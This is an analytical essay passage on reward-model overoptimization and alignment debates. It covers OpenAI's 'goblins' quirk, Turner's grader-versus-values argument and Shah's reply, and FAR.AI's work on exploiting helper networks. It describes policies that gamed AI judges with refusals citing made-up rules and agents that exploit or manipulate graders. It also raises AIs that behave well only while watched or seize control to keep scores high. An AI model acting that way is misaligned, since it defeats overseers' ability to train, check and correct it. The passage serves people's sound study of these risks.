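Leading reward models give some gibberish higher scores than good answers, so something must keep released models from producing it. There are four plausible explanations, and more than one could be true.

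One is that training doesn't move the policy far enough. The length-only experiment gives some evidence for this. When Singhal and colleagues removed the KL penalty, answers to the general conversation prompts grew from 98 tokens to 163, but their win rate against the original model fell from 64% to 51%. They suggest that the penalty had steered the policy away from repetitive text and toward descriptive text. On technical questions, removing the penalty made almost no difference.

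Limited drift also explains why training can still produce small habits. The first rise in goblins was a 2.75-fold increase. For the best policy under a KL penalty to increase a rare word's frequency that much, responses with the word need to score higher by β × ln 2.75, which is only about 0.1 points when β = 0.1. Long gibberish would probably need a far larger advantage. But a KL penalty can't be the main reason for the absence of gibberish, since many training recipes omit it. Policies trained with one such recipe learned to invent rules for an AI judge, and their text stayed readable.

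A better explanation is that every released chatbot begins as a model that writes well, and training builds on what it already writes. Metaphors with goblins must have appeared occasionally before any reward favored them, and each extra one could earn a little more reward. A story can likewise drift toward a wedding one plausible sentence at a time. There seems to be no such gradual path to the known gibberish.

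Because the reward model learned from so much human writing, it may respond mostly to features that people recognize, such as length, confidence and whimsy. Fein and colleagues greatly reduced the biases about length and doubt by removing one or a few directions from a reward model's internal features, which suggests that the model represents these qualities fairly simply.

This evidence is partly circular, however, because researchers test for biases they can name, and a bias that matched no human idea would be hard to look for. The same study includes one that comes close: reward models systematically favored or penalized responses according to how much they resembled the writing of particular language models. The simple correction didn't remove this bias, and a reader might never notice it in a single response. The gibberish that beat GPT-5 shows that human-like features don't determine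 the score everywhere.

The last explanation is that developers throw away the failures. If one training run in five ended in gibberish, the developers would see it within minutes, go back to an earlier version of the model or start again, and release something else. The public would never see the failed runs, so the absence of gibberish from released models is almost no evidence about how often training produces it.

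Odd habits pass through this filter much more easily. OpenAI notes that most faults in a model lower a test score or disturb a training metric, but the goblins did neither, and one goblin in one answer could be charming. Even a developer that notices an odd habit may patch the model instead of discarding it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. The filter alone would therefore produce the observed pattern, in which the public sees ordinary faults and a few oddities but not anything worse. The wedding parties and the "postponees" summaries fit this explanation, since both came from models that OpenAI never released. The public knows about them only because the researchers printed the summaries in an appendix and Christiano mentioned the weddings to janus.

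Developers do not always discard a faulty version before release. The Chinese company Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on September 22, 2026, and three days later replaced it, under the same name, with a version less prone to repeating itself. Xiaomi had found that the model tended to make the same tool call several times in one response. Nobody has shown that a faulty reward caused this, but the case shows that a conspicuous fault may be public only briefly.

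Only the companies know what their discarded models wrote, but researchers often publish failed runs, so experiments give a partial view of what companies filter out. None of the published runs against AI judges described earlier ended in long gibberish. This suggests that gibberish is uncommon in ordinary training, and that starting from a model that already writes readable text does much to prevent it. However, the policies were small and the runs short compared with those of a large company.

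### Whether the goblins support the prediction

A week after OpenAI's account appeared, the LessWrong essay *The goblins are the paperclips* called the episode the cleanest evidence yet for the mechanics behind Bostrom's paperclip story. In that story, a relative of the smiley-face one, an AI told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The essay argues that the goblins show the same process on a small scale, with a narrow reward leading to an unintended shortcut that spread to situations where nobody had asked for it.

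The essay uses this to answer the economist Joshua Gans, who has argued that an AI seeking power would hold back because it would have to create a more capable successor that it couldn't control. It replies that the goblins required no such strategic agent, only rewards and a network that uses the same parameters in every setting. The essay doesn't claim that this refutes Gans, whose argument concerns a different stage of the story, or that the goblins involved the independent goals or pursuit of resources that make the paperclip AI catastrophic.

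The essay also argues that similar exploits are probably common, and that people noticed this one because anyone can search for a noun. A shift in how often a model calls a tool, or in how it frames an ambiguous question, would be much harder to spot. This is plausible, and it would mean that difficulty of detection hides some exploits in addition to those that developers filter out. But it would hide subtle habits rather than alien ones, so it gives no reason to think that the undetected exploits are closer to molecular smiley faces.

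The goblins can also be read the opposite way, as evidence against the prediction. A large company optimized a frontier model against an imperfect reward, and the model still wrote readable answers, though with too many jokes of one kind. Goblins are a human idea, and a person trying to sound nerdy and playful might well mention one. If learned measures of approval had inhuman optima that training easily reached, we might expect much stranger outputs.

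Each reading is right about a different part of the prediction. The goblins show that ordinary training can find and amplify a quirk in a reward that its designers never noticed, even in a commercial model. They don't show that the reward's highest scores go to anything alien, because OpenAI looked for words that raised the score in normal responses rather than for the response with the highest possible score. They are also weak evidence that the highest scores don't go to anything alien, because OpenAI would never have released a model as GPT-5.4 if its training had ended in something inhuman.

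The reward may have learned the right concept. It presumably scored one response at a time, and in a single response a goblin may be the kind of playful touch the Nerdy instructions call for. The repetition is a problem only over many conversations, and a score for one response can't reflect how often the model has already made the same joke.

To settle this, OpenAI could show people pairs of Nerdy responses that differ only in whether they mention a goblin, and ask which fits the instructions better. If people chose the goblin version about as often as the reward scored it higher, the reward matched their judgment, and the fault lay in grading each response alone. If they mostly chose the other version, the reward did not match what people mean by playful, which would be a small, easily understood example of the error that Yudkowsky described.

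## From a flawed reward model to the goals of a powerful AI

A chatbot that mentions goblins too often is a nuisance, but the AI in Yudkowsky's story is a catastrophe because it acts on the recognizer's output and has the power to rearrange a galaxy. Chatbot developers instead use a reward model during training and then release the policy without it, so the reward model's errors can affect a powerful AI's goals only if something transfers them to the policy.

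A flawed reward model could lead to a powerful AI with the wrong goals by two obvious routes. Developers could build an AI that plans by searching for whatever a learned scorer rates highest, as in Hibbard's 2001 design, or training could leave an AI with goals of its own that differ from what people wanted. Experiments on reward models are direct evidence about the first kind of AI, because its scorer would be the same kind of network, but they are evidence only by analogy about goals that an AI acquires in training.

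### Turner's two children

The alignment researcher Alex Turner agrees with Yudkowsky that a powerful search will find a learned scorer's errors, but draws a different conclusion. In essays from 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker, Turner considered designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. He was about 95% confident that people won't train a grader that can withstand an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor.

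Turner also noticed that simpler goals don't make the problem easier. A superintelligent actor that maximized a grader's estimate of how many dogs it had petted would exploit the grader just as surely as one that maximized an estimate of human welfare. He concluded that the problem is making the grader's output the agent's goal, and that people should build agents without that goal.

His main example is a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She can make him care either about working hard and behaving well or about plans that she would rate as hard-working and well-behaved. At first both versions of the boy act alike. The boy who cares about ratings has a mental model of his mother and picks whichever plan the model rates highest. As he gets smarter, he exploits her crush on his gym teacher, which makes her overrate plans that involve the gym. When he is far smarter, he discovers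 that if he scribbles certain strange symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, the model returns a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9.

The boy who cares about working hard has no reason to use either the mundane exploit (the gym) or the alien one (the symbols). His idea of hard work may be slightly wrong, but he picks plans because he expects them to lead to hard work, and scribbling symbols on a blackboard doesn't lead to hard work.

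Turner doesn't claim that such an agent never makes mistakes. Anyone who picks the best-looking of several options tends to pick one they have overrated. This effect, called the optimizer's curse, gets worse with more options. If true values and errors are independent and normal with standard deviation 1, the best-looking of three plans is overrated by about 0.6 on average, and the best-looking of a billion by about 4.3. Heavy-tailed errors would make a search through a billion plans much worse. But people usually compare only a few plans, and they choose what to think about. Turner expects a reflective AI to avoid lines of thought that are likely to fool it, because being fooled would get it less of what it values.

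He also argues that values tolerate imperfection better than graders do. A love of candy might consist of thousands of small rules, one of which makes a person salivate on hearing the word. Without that rule, the person would still love candy. But when an agent searches every possible plan for the one a grader scores highest, the grader fails if it badly overrates even one plan.

None of this is an objection to using a reward model in training, because Turner is concerned with what the finished agent pursues. In his view, rewards shape an agent's habits and motives, but the agent need not end up wanting rewards.

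### Imperfect values can fail too

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that every plausible proposal has the same basic structure, in which people provide information about what is good and that information influences which plans the AI carries out. If the process goes slightly wrong, he argued, the AI's plans will be strongly selected for something slightly different, whether or not the design includes a grader. Shah asked why the mother wouldn't end up with a boy who values doing difficult things, enrolls in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades.

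The candy example doesn't address this, because Shah was worried about wrong rules, not missing ones. Suppose a trainer wants an AI to make diamonds but accidentally rewards it for making a picture of one, or for thoughts about making pretty, transparent rocks. The AI might later fill the universe with pictures of diamonds, or with clear quartz. It wouldn't be fooling a grader. Reflection wouldn't stop it, because its own values would give it no reason to object to either outcome.

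Shah also argued that an agent isn't safe just because it considers only two or three plans, since something still has to generate those plans, and they won't be random. He thought Turner's standard for graders was too strict, because a grader can make errors as long as the agent in question can't exploit them.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, looked at the problem from the programmer's side. A programmer wants diamonds, and either a grader or the AI itself has to have some understanding of what a diamond is. If that understanding differs from the programmer's, the AI may do something the programmer would call an exploit. When the misunderstanding is in the AI's own values, the programmer still doesn't get diamonds, but the conflict is easy to overlook because no part of the system is trying to fool another.

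Another participant defended Turner by arguing that even when training works exactly as intended, an agent built to maximize a grader's output has a reason to manipulate the grader, whereas an agent that values diamonds just makes diamonds. Shah answered that if everything had gone as intended, the grader would be perfect and no agent could manipulate it.

Turner's argument shows that even if a reward model has an alien optimum, it doesn't follow that an AI trained on it will produce that optimum. The gibberish that outscored GPT-5 would attract an agent only if the agent sought high scores from that particular reward model. But Shah and Byrnes are right that this leaves open Yudkowsky's original question of how a learned concept extends to cases absent from its training. A reflective agent can avoid what it would recognize as a mistake, but an AI whose concept of a smile includes molecular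 smiley faces wouldn't see them as a mistake.

### Networks that check other networks

Even if the finished AI doesn't pursue a grader's scores, developers will probably rely on learned graders to train and test it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR.AI, considers the consequences. It distinguishes the main system, which people will use, from its helpers, the networks that help train or check it. A reward model is one kind of helper. If the main system can exploit its helpers, the safety method built on them fails.

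FAR.AI rated this risk for several methods. The ratings are openly subjective.

| Method | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to do so | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| AI assistance for people who supervise difficult tasks | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
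| Amplifying an imitator by letting it question copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools that only test or inspect the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The incentive to fool the helper is high whenever it supplies the reward, since training then favors anything that succeeds. Imitation avoids most of this pressure, but it stops improving models at around human ability. Testing tools supply no reward, but they create some pressure when developers use the results to decide which training runs to abandon. This pressure is small if there are few runs. As with best-of-n sampling, keeping only the highest-rated of ten runs can make developers at most ten times as likely to end up with a bad model that fools the test.

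Networks can have exploitable errors even when they are very good at their task. Researchers at FAR.AI and elsewhere showed this with KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any person. They trained an opponent using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97% of games. The attack also worked against two other strong programs. Letting KataGo look further ahead made it harder to beat, but attacks still succeeded at search settings far above what superhuman play requires. The researchers chose Go because they expected it to be unusually hard to attack, since training a program to beat opponents should already remove most of its weaknesses.

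Defenses have a poor record even where researchers have studied them most. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk by Nicholas Carlini on attacks against image classifiers, describes a defense published at a leading computer security conference. The defended network classified about 92% of ordinary images correctly. Carlini changed one character in the attack's code to reverse the direction in which it followed the gradient, and accuracy fell to 5%.

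FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that people will solve the problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they will solve it afterward, and a 35% chance that they never will. It set a low bar for a solution: attackers may still cheat AI systems out of some resources, as long as they can't cause a catastrophe.

This is a strong case that helpers will have errors a determined adversary can find, but weaker evidence that the main system will be such an adversary. The program that beat KataGo was trained only to beat KataGo, while a policy in training is also learning to do its job. FAR.AI acknowledges that the "adversary" may be just a rather stupid training algorithm. A "high" rating for reward models could also mean anything from padded answers to disaster. The failures that have confirmed the rating since 2023, when systems were trained against reward models and AI judges, have mostly been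 padding, flattery and undeserved credit.

FAR.AI favors looking for alignment methods that work even when the helper models have errors. Quantilizers and KL penalties are modest examples, because they limit how much an optimizer can gain from an error even if nobody has found it.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares predict now

Yudkowsky's view of how AI goes wrong has changed since 2006. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die (*IABIED Book Review* quotes the thesis in full). In their account, the AI has goals of its own that training produced by accident, and it need not be maximizing a frozen recognizer's score.

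*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, explains how this could happen. Squirrels hoard nuts without knowing that winter is coming, because evolution could produce an urge to hoard far more easily than an understanding of winter. Gradient descent likewise strengthens whatever internal mechanism most easily improves behavior in training. If users reward flattery, the AI may develop a basic urge to flatter, rather than a wish to help people that sometimes leads it to praise them.

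The supplement adds that the data would still be ambiguous even if training could produce only coherent planners with long-term goals. "Do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful" fit the same examples equally well. This applies the argument of *Magical Categories* to the AI's goals instead of to a recognizer. The supplement asserts that current models are in fact learning to do whatever gets a thumbs-up.

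A model might flatter people because it has an urge to flatter or because it wants their approval, and we can't tell which from the flattery alone. We could tell from how it treats people who dislike flattery, because a model with the urge would keep flattering them, while a model that wanted approval, like the boy who cares about ratings, would notice their dislike and stop.

Soares expects the goals to be stranger than either. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he predicts that AIs will care about "correlates of the training signal in weird and specific ways". He compares this to how evolution favored ancestors who ate well, but people ended up with a taste for ice cream that depends on whether it is frozen or melted. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he added that technology can make a small mismatch grow. A liking for sugar and fat led people to healthy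 food until foods like Oreos were invented. He therefore doubts that the helpfulness of today's AIs will last.

If AIs acquire goals that way, the optimum that matters is the optimum of the AI's own goals, which no experiment on a reward model has measured. High-scoring gibberish is still a relevant example of how a learned measure can behave far from its training data.

In an essay responding to the book, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that it argues with vague theory and long parables where readers would expect evidence. The complaint is fair when applied to the food analogy, which leaves out a large difference between evolution and AI development. Developers can test a model on unusual cases, look at what it does and train it again, whereas evolution had no chance to adjust human tastes to Oreos before people had them.

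The analogy may also suggest a milder outcome than Soares intends. An Oreo exaggerates qualities that people already liked in food, and anyone can recognize it as something to eat, so it resembles padded text more than gibberish. The supplement also concedes that knowledge of nutrition sometimes changes what people eat. But a mismatch that looks mild can still be disastrous if a powerful enough agent acts on it. This is why Shah's example of quartz is worrying even though quartz looks much like diamond.

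### Knowing what people value and caring about it

Barnett had made a more specific case for optimism two years earlier, in 2023. Researchers at MIRI had long described it as difficult to specify a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones well enough that an AI could safely maximize it. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett argued that GPT-4 had come close to providing one. People can describe an outcome to GPT-4 and ask whether it is good, and the answer will usually be about as sensible as an ordinary person's.

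One of Barnett's examples is a 2017 talk in which Soares illustrated the problem with a story from the film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic portrayal of AI. Barnett expected that near-future AIs would not fail dramatically at a task like that, because GPT-4 already generally did what he meant rather than what he literally said.

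The standard reply is that an AI may know what people value without caring about it. A superintelligent AI would understand that nobody wants molecular smiley faces but could make them anyway, just as people understand that evolution favored sex because it leads to reproduction and still use contraception. This is a strong objection to the view that understanding human values is enough.

Barnett accepts the distinction but says that it misses his point. He argues that knowledge hidden inside an AI is of limited use because the AI might lie or stay silent, whereas anyone can ask GPT-4 for its judgments. He reads MIRI as having expected difficulty both in writing down what people value and in making an AI pursue it. He takes GPT-4 as evidence that the first is easier than expected, but does not claim that it solves the second.

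Experiments on AI judges have since tested something close to what Barnett described by optimizing a policy against a general language model's judgments. GPT-OSS-120B grades ordinary responses well, yet it gave top grades to the policy's refusals that cited made-up rules. The judge therefore fell short of Barnett's own definition, which requires a function that an AI can safely maximize.

This doesn't entirely refute Barnett, because that judge was far from the strongest model available in 2026, and some newer judges reject tricks that worked on older ones. He also thinks it unreasonable to demand more than human-level judgment, but his critics seem to have the better argument here, because how accurate a function must be depends on how hard something optimizes against it. Human-level judgment that is good enough for choosing among three plans may be far too inaccurate for choosing among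 all the plans a superintelligence could devise.

In *If AIs are trained on human data*, another page of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that knowing makes caring more likely, but not by enough to help much. They compare the change to asking monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet*, with spelling mistakes corrected, instead of the complete works of Shakespeare. This is vastly easier but still hopeless. They think an AI would have to care about people in exactly the right way, and that few of the possible ways are right.

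But unlike the monkeys' typing, training doesn't produce goals at random. If a network has already learned a concept of helpfulness from the text it was trained on, rewarding helpful answers could make helpfulness its goal with relatively little change. The same is true of human approval, which the network has also learned about and which fits the rewards slightly better wherever the annotators made mistakes. So knowledge of human values makes a good outcome easier to reach, but it doesn't determine whether the network ends up pursuing helpfulness or approval.

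Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose are far more optimistic than Yudkowsky. Their essay "AI is easy to control" puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, according to *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, a reply by a much more pessimistic writer. One of their central arguments is that developers have complete access to a network's weights and can adjust them directly to change how a model behaves, whereas parents and employers can only use rewards and punishments.

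*Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* answers that having the weights is very different from understanding them, and that research into what networks compute internally has been slow. Access to the weights can also help attackers. A report quoted by the University of Edinburgh concludes that a better understanding of models' internals has advanced both attacks and defenses, "without a clear winner". The limits of direct adjustment matter more here. Developers can push the weights in any direction, but they usually choose that direction with a reward or a set of examples, which have the same gaps as a reward model.

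Pope has also attacked the idea of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new domains while its values diverge from people's. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* reports that his essay on the subject won a $50,000 first prize from the foundation Open Philanthropy in September 2023. This dispute matters because Yudkowsky's argument against Hibbard relied on it being too late to label molecular smiley faces by the time the AI could make them. If abilities grow gradually, developers will meet many of the strange cases while they can still correct the AI's response to them.

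### Where the experiments differ from the story

Most experiments hold the reward model fixed, but developers can retrain it on new labels. Doing so repeatedly reduces overoptimization, so these experiments probably exaggerate the danger for a chatbot whose developers read its output and can start again. Retraining the reward model is less reassuring for an AI that acts in the world on its own goals. The AI's first serious mistake may be irreversible, and correcting the reward model doesn't change the AI unless developers retrain it too. An AI that understood its situation and wanted to keep its goals would also have a reason to behave well whenever people were collecting labels.

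A reward model usually scores text, whereas the AI in the story changes the physical world. The experiments overstate the danger in one respect, because a policy can write gibberish as easily as prose, but an agent can't carry out a plan made of scrambled tokens and has to choose among plans that would work. But they also leave out some dangers. Annotators have seen almost none of the situations that a powerful AI could create, and an AI that acts in the world can interfere with the people or machines that judge it. Marklund and colleagues' theorem also implies that a proxy may need vastly more information about people's preferences to be safe for such an AI than to be safe for a chatbot. On balance, the differences between text and the physical world support Yudkowsky's view.

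The difference between training and planning probably matters most. Training can strengthen only what a policy already writes, and it seems to have trouble crossing the low-scoring region between good prose and high-scoring gibberish. A planner that understood its scorer could work out which outputs score highly and produce them without crossing that region, much as an attacker with access to the weights can. Larger policies have been found to exploit a reward model no sooner than smaller ones, but this is little reassurance about planners, because those policies weren't planning against the reward model. An agent of the kind Turner recommends avoids this particular danger because it doesn't search for high scores when it plans. Best-of-n sampling is an intermediate case, since it searches for high scores when the model is in use, but n limits how far the search can go.

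In the story, Hibbard's machines fill the galaxy with smiley faces because they value the total amount of happiness, so every additional smile counts. A reward model, by contrast, gives one score to one response, and a second copy of the best response adds nothing to it. An AI that wanted only a high score might therefore need very little. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers give such an AI the reward it wants, so that it has less reason to cheat or resist them. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, doesn't expect this to work indefinitely. It still sees a high risk that such AIs will take control once they are vastly more powerful than humanity. For instance, an AI that wanted its score to stay high forever would have a reason to make sure that nobody could ever lower it.
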